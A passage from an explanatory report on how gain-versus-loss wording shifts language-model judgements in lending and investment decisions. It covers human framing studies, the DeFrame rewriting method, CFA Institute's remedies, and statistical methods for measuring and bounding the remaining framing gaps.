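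Two of the other measures worsened with the instruction. Direct reversals rose from 6 pairs to 18, though the researchers don't treat this as a reliable increase, and a few scenarios repeated three times could account for all of it. The evidence for a change in actionability is stronger. Average actionability scores were the same under both frames with the plain conversational prompts, but 0.136 points higher under the loss frame with the instruction (interval 0.069 to 0.202). The instructed models disagreed less about what to do, but their advice was a little firmer after the loss wording. The request to mention missing information may have contributed, since the scenarios leave out so much, but the experiment didn't test the parts of the instruction separately.

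Similar attempts with people have had mixed results. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, gave some participants a questionnaire meant to counter framing before they chose a lung cancer treatment. The treatment figures came in three formats. With the questionnaire, the number of formats that showed a framing effect fell from two to none among younger adults but rose from one to two among older adults. Averaging the two age groups would have hidden this difference, and averaging three models could hide a similar one.

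### People who read both frames

Studies of people give some idea of where a balanced answer might fall. The surgery-or-radiation problem comes from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), which tested different versions of the treatment data on 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Later researchers added a group that read both the survival and the mortality figures.

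In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) gave a version of the problem to 404 first-year medical students in China. In this version, of 100 patients who had surgery, 50 lived through the operation and 40 were alive after five years. Of 100 patients who had radiation, all lived through the treatment and 20 were alive after five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery).

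| Role | Survival figures | Both | Mortality figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding for themselves | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Write G, L and B for the average answers under the gain frame, the loss frame and both together. The position of the balanced answer between the two frames is

w = (B − L) / (G − L)

The value w is 1 if people who read both figures answer like those who read the gain frame, and 0 if they answer like those who read the loss frame. For the students advising a patient, w = 0.87/1.25, or about 0.7. The answers of those who read both figures differed reliably from the mortality group's but not from the survival group's. For students deciding for themselves, the wording had no statistically significant effect, so w means little.

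Peng and colleagues call the version with both figures "neutral", but it clearly didn't produce an answer midway between the others. (The paper's statistics need some caution. The abstract reports an interaction between the student's role and the frame, while the results section describes it as not significant.)

Two other studies found a similar pattern. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, showed 451 people awaiting jury duty graphs of survival, mortality or both. Peng and colleagues report that those who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than those in the other two groups. A trial summarised in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* compared positive, negative and mixed descriptions of a cancer treatment that was more effective but more toxic. People found the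 treatment less desirable after the negative description than after the positive or mixed one.

If models behaved the same way, a balanced prompt would mainly undo the effect of the loss frame and leave gain-frame answers much as they were. But Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found that people's preferences after seeing both statistics depend on how much data they see. When patients read both survival and mortality at one month, one year and five years, they preferred the option people usually choose from mortality figures alone. With data for six time points, patients and physicians preferred the option usually chosen from survival figures. Every description gave both statistics, so the amount of detail must have changed the preference.

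When a description gives both frames, the share of people who choose an option can also fall outside the range between the shares for each frame alone. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) adapted the disease problem to COVID-19 and put it to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020. Respondents chose between two ways of relaxing restrictions, one with a sure outcome and one a gamble. According to the weighted figures in the *Appendix to Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025), 57% chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, 52% when they read about deaths and 66% when they read about both.

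The usual framing effect did not appear here, since the 5-point difference between the single frames could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The difference between "both" and "lives saved" is more surprising, but it is statistically significant only after weighting (p = 0.03, against 0.13 without). Dividing by the 5-point gap would give w = 2.8, which mostly reflects how small and uncertain the gap is, so a position between two frames is worth calculating only when the frames clearly differ.

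Druckman's *Evaluating framing effects* argues that people who read both formats provide a baseline for measuring how strongly each frame moves preferences. For the loan, the baseline would show whether the gain frame makes a model too generous, the loss frame makes it too strict, or both, which the framing gap alone does not show. But the baseline depends on how the researcher writes it, as the study with three and six points in time shows, so calling it the model's true preference would go too far.

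Giving both figures may help people understand the numbers, whatever its effect on their choices. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, people who saw both curves answered questions about the data more accurately than those who saw only mortality curves. However, people who saw only survival curves also did better than the mortality-only group, so the improvement didn't require both curves. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a survey of doctors and recent hospital patients in Geneva, whose decisions were most accurate with a format that combined survival, mortality and the relative reduction in mortality. Because that format also included the relative reduction, the result can't be attributed solely to showing both probabilities. The same treatment seemed most beneficial when respondents read only the relative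 reduction and least beneficial when they read only survival rates, and doctors were about as susceptible to this effect as patients.

### The order of the two halves

A balanced sentence must put one outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues always began with the positive one. Their template is therefore a mild gain frame if models give more weight to the first number, or a mild loss frame if they give more weight to the last. Neither effect would change the published results, because both members of every pair had the same order.

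The human studies don't settle this, because their balanced versions mixed the orders. In the pandemic problem, the sure option began with the 400 deaths and the gamble began with the chance of saving all 600 people. If the first half of each option had mattered most, the sure option should have looked worse, but more people chose it than under either single frame. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect of order, because the balanced version also differed from the others in other ways. For example, it repeated that the 200 survivors were "of those 600", which the version about deaths did not.

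For AI models, the available evidence concerns the order of options. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option, on choices between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. In one scenario, the loss frame lowered the probability for the gamble by 14.22 percentage points when the certain option came first, but by only 7.11 points when the gamble came first. Reversing the order halved the framing effect. (The direction is also unusual, since a loss frame normally makes people more willing to gamble.)

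In the other scenario, Jev's choices also depended on the order of the options. Under the loss frame, it picked the certain option in all 250 answers when that option came first and in 235 of 250 when it came second. This fits the strong order effects that Ge and colleagues found in conversational models. But a model that tends to pick the first of two options won't necessarily give more weight to the first of two probabilities in a balanced sentence, because both probabilities describe the same loan.

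A bank could test this with two versions of the balanced sentence, one starting with the 92% chance of no default and the other with the 8% chance of default. It would then check whether answers to the two versions differ from each other more than repeated answers to the same version do. Borderline loans would make the best test cases.

If the order does matter, each way of handling it has a drawback. Always starting with the same outcome keeps the answers consistent but biases them all in one direction. Choosing the order at random removes the overall bias, but two identical applicants may then get different answers by chance. The bank could instead ask the model once in each order, average the two risk scores and send the loan to an officer whenever the recommendations differ, but that doubles the number of calls to the model. Putting the probabilities in a table wouldn't avoid the problem,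 because one row still comes first.

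## Rewriting the prompt by hand or with a second model

A bank that stores each borrower's chance of default in a database can automatically fill in a template that gives both the chance of default and the chance of repayment. But the figure may instead arrive in a broker's letter or an analyst's memo that gives only one of the two, and that sentence must be rewritten before the model decides. A person or a second model can do this, or the deciding model can do it as an extra step.

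### Nine models and ten investment scenarios

In CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi compared rewriting by a person with rewriting by a model. (CFA Institute is a professional body for investment analysts and portfolio managers.) They sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The prompts covered ten hypothetical scenarios, including drawdown performance (how far a portfolio has fallen from its peak), client retention, credit defaults, concentration risk, stress testing and portfolio performance. Only the positive or negative presentation of the financial information changed. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) describes the models' assessments as scores.

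If the researchers divided the prompts evenly, each model answered 90 per scenario, which is enough to detect a large framing gap. But if those 90 covered the original prompts and all three remedies, each frame had only about 11 answers per condition, too few to rank the remedies for one model in one scenario.

Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects for drawdown performance and client retention. Both are easy to state positively or negatively. For example, a fund could report that it has fallen 20% from its peak or is worth 80% of it, and that it lost 8% of its clients or kept 92%. Pisaneschi suggests in NDTV Profit's *AI Bias In Investing Cannot Be Eliminated, But It Can Be Governed* that the language used about these two subjects can carry emotional weight. That would fit the explanation based on association, although "default" is also a negative word, and credit defaults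 were not one of the two subjects with the strongest effects.

CFA Institute's public summary gives no figures for the framing gap in any scenario or for the gap left after each remedy, and it omits the scoring scale and the wording used for credit defaults. A lender can learn that credit defaults showed a weaker or less consistent effect than the top two scenarios, but not whether the effect was large enough to matter. Since all nine models came from one developer, the results may not hold for other developers' models. CFA Institute advises firms to compare models from different providers.

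### Definitions, people and detection models

The researchers tried three remedies. Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Presenting both the positive and negative perspectives by hand, which they call the "human-in-the-loop" method, reduced it most. A separate model that detected and restructured biased prompts worked well in most cases but did not outperform the manual method.

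The definition's failure fits Pisaneschi's remark that models can recognise a bias in principle and still reproduce it in practice. Simply telling a model to avoid bias didn't help significantly either. Frame-robust prompting did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, cutting category changes by a third. This may be because it told the models to work out both probabilities, while a definition only describes the mistake. But that is a guess, because the two experiments used different models, tasks and measures.

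That the person ranked first is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks. If rewriting made the positive and negative versions identical, the framing gap had to close, as it did with balanced presentation in FrameBench-HPS, and the detection model could at best have tied. The person may also have had an advantage that a bank analyst would lack, because a researcher who has written both versions of a prompt already knows which sentence contains the framing.

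For the loan, "both perspectives" could mean giving the 92% along with the 8%, or it could mean adding arguments, such as that the borrower has a steady job but works in a shrinking industry. Those arguments would add new facts, which raises the same problem as the cards in the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand.

Pisaneschi argues that having a human in the loop must mean more than approving a model's answer, and that reviewers should be able to restructure the prompt. This matters for framing because a loan officer who sees a single "no" can't tell that the same file would have produced "uncertain" with the other wording. Both the answer and its explanation may be plausible. The officer has to see the prompt, and preferably also the model's answer to the prompt with the opposite framing.

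### How DeFrame works

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) describes a method that calls a single model four times per question to do all the rewriting and answering. The table traces a question from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, in which everyone has left a party except Barbara and Richard. The text contains no evidence about how either behaved, so the correct answer is "undetermined".

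| Call | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answers the question as usual | Who was acting calm and reasonably? "Richard" |
| Rephrase | Finds the phrase that carries the frame and replaces it with its opposite | Who was acting irrationally? |
| Write a guideline | Writes a paragraph of rules for answering both questions consistently | Gender must not affect the answer; without evidence, answer "cannot determine" |
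| Revise | Checks the first answer against the guideline, then keeps it or changes it | "Undetermined" |

Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, gave the first answer. When asked who was acting irrationally, the same model answered "undetermined". The guideline and the revised answer in the table are illustrations.

The idea comes from a psychological theory that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slower, more deliberate kind. Lim and colleagues treat the first answer as intuitive and the other three calls as deliberation, but they don't claim that models actually think in these two ways.

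Unlike a balanced template, DeFrame keeps the original question and has the model write a new guideline each time, so the positively and negatively framed prompts can remain different. If the answers still agree, the model has become less sensitive to the wording, at least when it is given the guideline.

### What Lim and colleagues measured

They tested the method on social bias, not on probabilities. Their measure, framing disparity, is the difference in a model's bias between the two kinds of question:

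framing disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

Bias scores on BBQ range from −100 to 100. A positive score means the answers follow stereotypes, and a model that always answers "undetermined" scores 0. Without any remedy, bias was on average twice as large under negative wording as under positive. The main tests used eight open models that are small by current standards (3 to 14 billion parameters), but the disparity persisted in five larger ones.

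Framing disparity can be zero even when the framing gap is large. Suppose a model approves 90% of loan applications from both men and women under one wording and 50% from both under another. Its bias is zero under both wordings, so its framing disparity is also zero, even though the change in wording lowers the approval rate by 40 percentage points. A bank that wants to know whether "8% will default" and "92% will not default" lead to the same advice would have to measure the framing gap separately.

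DeFrame reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% on average and the bias score by 93%. This may be partly because its guideline step includes an instruction to use a phrase such as "cannot determine" when evidence is insufficient. That was the correct answer to every BBQ question Lim and colleagues used. With DeFrame, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B had a disparity of exactly zero on questions about disability, the same result they would get by answering "cannot determine" every time.

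The same fallback would be less welcome in loan decisions, because a model that answers "uncertain" to every application has no framing gap, but the bank would have to send every file to a loan officer. Any test of DeFrame on loans should therefore report how often the model still gives a definite answer.

Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the size of the framing disparity for Llama 3.1 8B, ignoring its direction. The last column comes from DoNotAnswer-Framed, a set of provocative questions about stereotypes, where bias is the percentage of harmful responses.

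| Steps after the first answer | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Revise | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Write a guideline, revise | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Rephrase, write a guideline, revise | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Asking the model to check its answer for bias accounted for most of the improvement on disability and race. Rephrasing, the step that introduces the opposite frame, made a clear difference on disability and little elsewhere. Lim and colleagues conclude that all three steps are needed for a reliable reduction across framings. The table supports that for disability, but for race the version without rephrasing did about as well.

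### The test closest to a loan

The third benchmark, 70Decisions-Framed, consists of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim for flood damage. In the opposite frame, the question is whether the insurer should reject it. The facts stay the same, so the benchmark tests the form of the question more than the framing of a statistic. Still, it is the closest of the three to a lending decision.

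Here bias is the difference between two groups in the log-odds of a favourable decision. Between women and men, the average size of the framing disparity across the eight models fell from 0.168 to 0.075. About nine tenths of that improvement came from one model, Qwen2.5 7B, whose disparity fell from 0.783 to 0.107. The average for the other seven fell only from 0.080 to 0.070, and the disparity grew in three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B). Lim and colleagues ran this benchmark only once because of its size, so some of the small changes may be noise.

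The paper also compares DeFrame with eight simpler prompting methods, including plain instructions to treat groups equally. All of them reduced the disparity on BBQ. On the harmful questions, they lowered the overall rate of harmful responses but often left a gap between the wordings, and on the yes-or-no decisions they sometimes widened the gap. A model can therefore become less biased on average without becoming more consistent. This bias differs from the one in the investment scenarios, but in both cases instructions alone did not reliably remove the difference between frames.

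### Missed frames

A rewriter can't correct a sentence it doesn't recognise as one-sided. Even people building a benchmark can overlook the direction of a question. In the original version of 70Decisions, a "yes" counted as favourable in all 9,450 questions with explicit demographic details. Lim and colleagues had a model judge the questions and people verify its judgements, and found that 270 (2.9%) were negatively framed.

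A detection model might also miss one frame more often than the other. "8% will default" looks like bad news, while "92% will not default" could pass for an ordinary description. Suppose the deciding model gives a loan an average risk score of 2.0 under the gain frame, 3.0 under the loss frame and 2.3 when it reads both probabilities. These are the gaps that would remain:

| What the detection model rewrites | Score for gain-frame files | Score for loss-frame files | Remaining gap |
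|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the loss sentences | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Only the gain sentences | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Both | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

If the detection model instead misses a random tenth of the sentences in each frame, the average gap is only 0.1. But in 19% of pairs, it would miss at least one of the two sentences, leaving a gap of 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0. The phrase "in most cases" in CFA Institute's account of its detection model could describe a pattern like this, with many prompts fully repaired and some not repaired at all.

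A detection model may also make the opposite mistake and flag a sentence because it contains bad news, even though the sentence isn't one-sided. For example, "The borrower missed three payments last year" has no complementary probability to add, so a rewriter that always tries to add balance might invent a favorable detail about the borrower.

### A correct rewrite of the 8% statement

Take the sentence "There is an 8% chance that the borrower will default." The rewriter first identifies the event (default) and its probability (8%). It then negates the event, which gives "will not default", and subtracts the probability from 100%, which gives 92%. Finally it writes both halves in a fixed order, with no adjectives:

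"The probability that the borrower will not default is 92%; the probability that the borrower will default is 8%."

The terms used earlier (a 4% return without default and a 40% loss with default) still give an expected profit of 0.48%. If the original sentence had specified a period, such as one year, both halves would need to include it.

### A faulty rewrite

DeFrame's instructions for the rephrasing step tell the model to replace the evaluative phrase with its antonym and to leave every other word and number alone. That works for questions such as whether a claim should be approved or rejected. Applied literally to the loan, it would produce:

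"There is an 8% chance that the borrower will repay."

The rewrite changed the outcome but kept the same number. If the deciding model treats repayment as the opposite of default, the chance of default is now 92%. The expected result becomes 0.08 × 4% − 0.92 × 40%, a loss of 36.48%. On a $10,000 loan, an expected profit of $48 has become an expected loss of $3,648. A model that rejects the loan after this rewrite is responding correctly to a false statement. A capable rewriter might correct the number despite the instruction, but Lim and colleagues had no reason to test this. To use their method on statistics, a bank would need to change the instruction so that the number changes with the outcome.

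This mistake is at least easy to catch, because an 8% chance of default and an 8% chance of repayment don't add up to 100%. The numbers in each of the rewrites below do add up to 100%, but the rewrites are still wrong.

| Rewrite | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| 8% will not default; 92% will default | The two numbers have changed places |
| 92% will repay in full and on time; 8% will default | Some borrowers pay late or renegotiate, so the first figure is too high (85% in the earlier example) |
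| There is a 92% chance of getting the money back and an 8% chance of losing it | It implies that the bank recovers nothing after a default |
| There is a solid 92% chance of no default and only an 8% chance of default | "Solid" and "only" add a favourable judgement |

Software can catch the swapped numbers by comparing each one with the original sentence. It can also search for loaded words from a list. The errors about repayment and recovery are harder to catch, because a program would need information about what counts as a default and what happens after one.

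A model can write faulty opposites even when no numbers are involved. In DoNotAnswer-Framed, a question about why males are always so logical is paired with one about why females are always so emotional, though neither claim follows from the other. Only 52 of the 95 original questions about stereotypes had a meaningful opposite, which is a reason to let a rewriter leave some sentences unchanged. For 70Decisions-Framed, Lim and colleagues checked the model's opposites by hand.

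The rewriter may also be sensitive to framing. A model asked to add a positive perspective might write a weaker case for the loan after reading "8% chance of default" than after reading "92% chance of no default". The two rewritten files would then contain the same pair of numbers, but their arguments would still reflect the original framing. A person could do the same thing, given that physicians have shown framing effects as large as those of patients.

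### The cost of each method

DeFrame needs four calls for every question, compared with one to three for the methods that Lim and colleagues tested against it. For 10,000 loan applications, DeFrame would need 40,000 calls. Checking each file once with a detection model before making the decision would need 20,000, and a template would need 10,000. DeFrame also takes longer, because it must rephrase the question before it writes the guideline, and write the guideline before it revises the answer.

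Rewriting by hand is slower still. At three minutes each, 10,000 applications would take 500 hours. Reviewers may also miss frames as they tire, so the large reduction that a person achieved in an experiment may not last through a full working week. CFA Institute presents the detection model as faster and easier to use at scale, and recommends human review especially for decisions that are consequential, high-risk or difficult to reverse.

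### Letting software write the sentence

Many of the errors above arise because the rewriter composes new text. A bank could instead have the second model only extract the event, its probability and the period from the broker's letter. Ordinary software would then subtract the probability from 100% and fill in the template. The second model could still pick out the wrong number, but it could no longer add "only" or confuse "will not default" with "will repay on time". The software would also have to delete the broker's original sentence, which would otherwise keep its framing in the prompt. This arrangement needs two calls per file, the same as a detection model. No published experiment has compared it with free rewriting.

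The bank can test whichever rewriter it chooses before looking at any lending decisions. Pisaneschi recommends testing a whole workflow with paired prompts, which contain the same facts but differ in framing, order or context. The bank can test the rewriter alone by giving it the same file twice, once with "8% will default" and once with "92% will not default", and comparing the two rewritten files. If they match word for word and the numbers are right, the original frame is gone and the deciding model can't respond to it. If they differ, a person can see which words to correct. The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the rewriting model, and include some files with no one-sided statistic to check that the rewriter leaves them unchanged.

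## How to interpret the difference that remains

After any of these remedies, a bank will still find loans for which the two frames produce different answers. Some of those answers would have differed even if the model had been given the same prompt twice. Zhang and colleagues measured this same-frame disagreement by generating three answers to each conversational prompt and comparing them in pairs. Even at temperature 0, the recommendations differed in 7.12% of comparisons (95% interval 5.56% to 8.68%). When they compared each of the three gain answers with each of the three loss answers, the recommendations differed in 34.32% of comparisons (31.45% to 37.09%).

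The extra 27.20 percentage points of disagreement between answers are far too many to be noise. They are harder to convert into a framing gap, because disagreement doesn't rise in proportion to the gap.

### From disagreement to the framing gap

The model gives a particular answer with probability p_gain under the gain frame and p_loss under the loss frame. Each sum below is over the answers yes, no and uncertain. Two independent answers under the gain frame match with probability Σ p_gain², so they disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_gain². The probability of disagreement is 1 − Σ p_loss² for two independent answers under the loss frame, and 1 − Σ p_gain p_loss for one answer under each frame.

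Subtracting the average same-frame disagreement from the cross-frame disagreement gives

(1 − Σ p_gain p_loss) − ½(1 − Σ p_gain²) − ½(1 − Σ p_loss²)

= ½ Σ (p_gain² − 2 p_gain p_loss + p_loss²)

= ½ Σ (p_gain − p_loss)²

The result is zero only if the model gives every answer equally often under both frames.

Suppose a model approves a loan 80% of the time after reading "92% will not default" and 60% of the time after reading "8% will default", and rejects it otherwise.

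| Pair of answers | Calculation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both under the gain frame | 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) | 32% |
| Both under the loss frame | 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) | 48% |
| Average of the two rows above | (32% + 48%) / 2 | 40% |
| One under each frame | 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) | 44% |

A 20-point framing gap therefore adds only 4 points of disagreement, from an average of 40% within frames to 44% across them. A researcher might dismiss that difference, even though the gain wording would lead to 20 more approvals per 100 applications. The cross-frame figure is also lower than the 48% disagreement between two answers under the loss frame, so comparing it with the noise in one frame alone can mislead.

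When only two answers are possible, the extra disagreement is the square of the gap. One extra percentage point of disagreement corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points, and 25 extra points correspond to a gap of 50.

### A large effect on a minority of decisions

The 27.20 extra points in the experiment are an average over many combinations of scenario, probability and model. If every combination had the same gap between two answers, that gap would be about 52 points (the square root of 0.272). The average would also be the same if the frame changed the answer completely in about 27% of combinations and had no effect on the rest.

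The low noise level rules out an effect spread evenly across decisions. If every decision had a 52-point gap, the model could at best always say "yes" under one frame and say "yes" 48% of the time under the other. Repeated answers under the same frame would then disagree about 25% of the time on average, but the measured figure was 7.12%. Most of the effect must therefore come from a minority of decisions in which the frame nearly always changes the answer. If loans behave the same way, a bank should look for the few files that are very sensitive to wording, because a typical file will show little effect.

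Three answers per frame are too few to identify such a file with confidence. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a suitable test. It compares the similarity among answers to one prompt with the similarity between those answers and the answers to a changed prompt. It then shuffles all the answers between the two prompts many times and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

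Suppose the model answers "yes" three times under the gain frame and "no" three times under the loss frame. Six answers can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 2 of these separate the "yes" answers from the "no" answers completely. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so even the most extreme result misses the usual 0.05 cut-off. With four answers per frame, a complete split would give a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

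The test also works on written explanations, using a score for how similar two texts are in meaning. Rauba and colleagues caution that a negative result means only that this score detected no shift. For example, a score that mainly measures topic might barely distinguish a cautious approval from a cautious rejection.

### The right noise level for each remedy

With both probabilities stated, the recommendations differed in 6.68% of pairs, close to the same-frame disagreement of 7.12%. But the 7.12% comes from prompts that stated only one probability, and a remedy can change the noise as well as the framing gap. A different balanced prompt might keep the broker's original sentence and also produce 6.68% disagreement across frames. If its same-frame disagreement were also 6.68%, no framing gap would remain, but if it were 2%, the extra 4.68 points could reflect a gap of about 22 points.

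Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate noise figure for either remedy. The balanced prompts don't need one, because their text was identical in both frames, so the 6.68% is noise.

With frame-robust prompting, the gain and loss prompts still differ. Recommendations differed in 22.83% of pairs with the instruction and 34.20% without it. How much of the framing effect survived depends on how often the instructed models would change their recommendation when given the same prompt again, and that figure is missing. The first column below assumes a value for it, and the last compares the extra disagreement with the 27.08 points found without the instruction.

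| Same-frame disagreement with the instruction | Extra disagreement across frames | Share of the original extra that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19.8 points | 73% |
| 7.12%, as without the instruction | 15.7 points | 58% |
| 12% | 10.8 points | 40% |

The average risk shift doesn't need this correction, because random variation raises some scores and lowers others and so tends to cancel out. The shift fell from 0.363 to 0.154, about 42% of its original size. Given the uncertainty in the second figure alone, the remaining share could be anywhere from 28% to 57%.

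Average changes that ignore direction do contain noise, because every random rise or fall adds to them. The subtraction used for recommendations works for these too. With F(k) for the chance that a score is k or lower,

average cross-frame difference − average same-frame difference = Σ (F_gain(k) − F_loss(k))²

where k runs from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale. Self-rated confidence changed by an average of 0.477 points between frames with the conversational prompts and 0.400 with the instruction. The balanced prompts were identical, so their 0.145 is noise. If the noise was similar in the other two conditions, the instruction reduced the framing part from 0.332 to 0.255, leaving about 77% of it. The instruction therefore seems to have done much less for confidence than for risk scores.

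### Harmless rewording as a second kind of noise

Repeating a prompt exactly may understate the variation that a bank will meet, because brokers also vary their wording within a frame. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great. They sampled 168,700 answers to each of two versions of the question. The share of "yes" answers was 87.0% for "RA Fisher" and 94.8% for "R.A. Fisher". (The paper presents the dots as the only change, but a figure caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the wording may have changed too.)

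With that many answers, an ordinary significance test will find a difference between almost any two prompts. Acharyya and colleagues call such a result statistically but not operationally significant, because the user regards the two questions as the same.

Their remedy is to compare a new prompt with a whole set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. They estimate the chance of "yes" for each prompt in the set and take the distance from the new prompt to the nearest one:

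T = min |p̂_j − p̂′|

Here p̂_j is the estimate for prompt j in the set, and p̂′ is the estimate for the new prompt. The test reports a difference only if T exceeds a chosen limit. A larger set covers more harmless variation, but an inaccurate estimate is then more likely to be close to p̂′ by chance and hide a real difference. With a fixed budget, more prompts also mean fewer answers to each.

For the loan, the set could contain several gain-frame sentences, such as "the borrower has a 92% chance of avoiding default". If approval ranges from 74% to 83% across these sentences, the 60% under the loss frame is 14 points below the range. If approval ranges from 58% to 83%, the 60% falls within the range, so the bank has a general problem with wording and can't attribute the lower approval rate to the frame. Every sentence in the set must use the gain frame, because including a loss-frame sentence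 would define the framing effect as harmless from the start.

Zhang and colleagues wrote only one conversational version of each scenario, so they couldn't measure variation among such versions. They could still get a rough second noise level, without new calls to the models, by comparing answers to the gain framing in the original template with answers to the gain framing in the conversational prompt. However, those two styles differ more than two brokers' sentences might.

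### Shifts that cancel

Rises and falls cancel in an average, so an average shift near zero doesn't mean that the wording had no effect. Publishing both the average signed change (s) and the average absolute change (a) lets readers separate rises from falls. Rises contribute (a + s)/2 and falls contribute (a − s)/2. For self-rated confidence in FrameBench-HPS, this gives the following:

| Chance of success | Average change, loss minus gain | Average change, ignoring direction | From rises | From falls |
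|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.555 | 0.713 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.194 | 0.580 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 80% | −0.138 | 0.625 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

At an 80% chance of success, the average change in confidence is small only because sizeable rises and falls nearly cancel. Some of both will be noise, but the frame still seems to influence confidence even when the average change is close to zero.

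Opposite shifts can also come from different models. On the full benchmark, the loss frame raised actionability by 0.732 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.524 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it by 0.389 in GPT-4o-mini. With the conversational prompts, the average actionability shift for these three models was exactly zero. If the models kept their earlier directions, the average could be zero despite a substantial effect in each model.

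Differences in recommendations can also cancel out. If a model approves half the loans only under the gain frame and the other half only under the loss frame, its approval rate is 50% under both. The formula for extra disagreement detects this only if the researcher applies it to each loan separately and then averages the results, because applying it to the pooled approval rates gives zero.

### When a gap is small enough to ignore

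Tests of a remedy often end with a gap that isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't mean the framing effect has gone. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, there may be no meaningful difference, or the test may have had too little data to detect one. A test can show that a gap is too small to matter, though no amount of data can show that it is exactly zero.

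To do this, a bank first decides how large a gap it would tolerate, such as 5 percentage points in the approval rate. It then tests whether the data rule out a true gap of +5 points or more, and whether they rule out a gap of −5 points or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the bank can treat the frames as equivalent in practice. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. (The figure is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.)

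*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes four possible outcomes of combining this procedure with an ordinary significance test. The invented results below illustrate them for a 5-point threshold.

| Answers per frame | Approval, gain and loss | 90% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% and 76% | −5.6 to 13.6 | −7.5 to 15.5 | Undetermined |
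| 5,000 | 80% and 79.5% | −0.8 to 1.8 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Equivalent, no detectable gap |
| 5,000 | 80% and 78% | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.4 to 3.6 | A real gap, but small enough to tolerate |
| 100 | 80% and 60% | 9.6 to 30.4 | 7.6 to 32.4 | A real gap, not shown to be tolerable |

Neither of the top two results is statistically significant, but only the one with 5,000 answers supports a claim that the remedy worked.

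GPT-4.1's result with four information cards is an example of a small but detectable gap. The gap in safe choices was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.4, which is entirely above zero and below the 10-point threshold that Chandramouli and Gernand set. In their regressions, the loss wording had a statistically significant effect in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, including several with gaps below 10 points.

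The choice of threshold can decide the conclusion. Their main comparison has 24 combinations, counting the runs without cards. None of the intervals lies wholly within 5 points of zero, 2 lie wholly within 10 points, and 6 lie wholly within 15. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the results could make the models look more or less steady.

Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for setting the threshold, and suggest asking what smallest result would change practice. If the bank assesses 5,000 applicants a year under each frame, a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates means about 250 more approvals in one group than the other, and the bank can decide whether it would accept that. When no practical or theoretical limit is available, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. This would suit a bank badly, because a smaller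 test would let it dismiss a larger gap.

Narrow thresholds need a lot of data. Adapting the approximate formula that Lakens gives for comparing two averages, the number of answers needed under each frame is

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_β/2)² / Δ²

where p is the approval rate, Δ is the threshold, and the two z values depend on the error rates the bank accepts. For approval near 80%, a 5-point threshold and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true gap is zero, n is about 1,100. A 10-point threshold needs about 275. These should be answers about many different loans, since 1,100 answers about one loan would show only how the model treats that loan.

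### What an average over models or scenarios can hide

GPT-4.1's result with two cards depends on how the researchers combine the scenarios. Its gap was at most 2 points in the original scenarios but 22 points in the mirrored ones. Weighting both sets equally gives a gap of 11 points, above the threshold. Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote paraphrases, but only of the original scenarios. Including them gives the original scenarios three times the weight of the mirrored ones, and the gap falls to 5 points, within the threshold. Across all six models, including the paraphrases raised the number of combinations within the threshold from 2 to 6 of 18, partly because the additional runs also narrowed the intervals.

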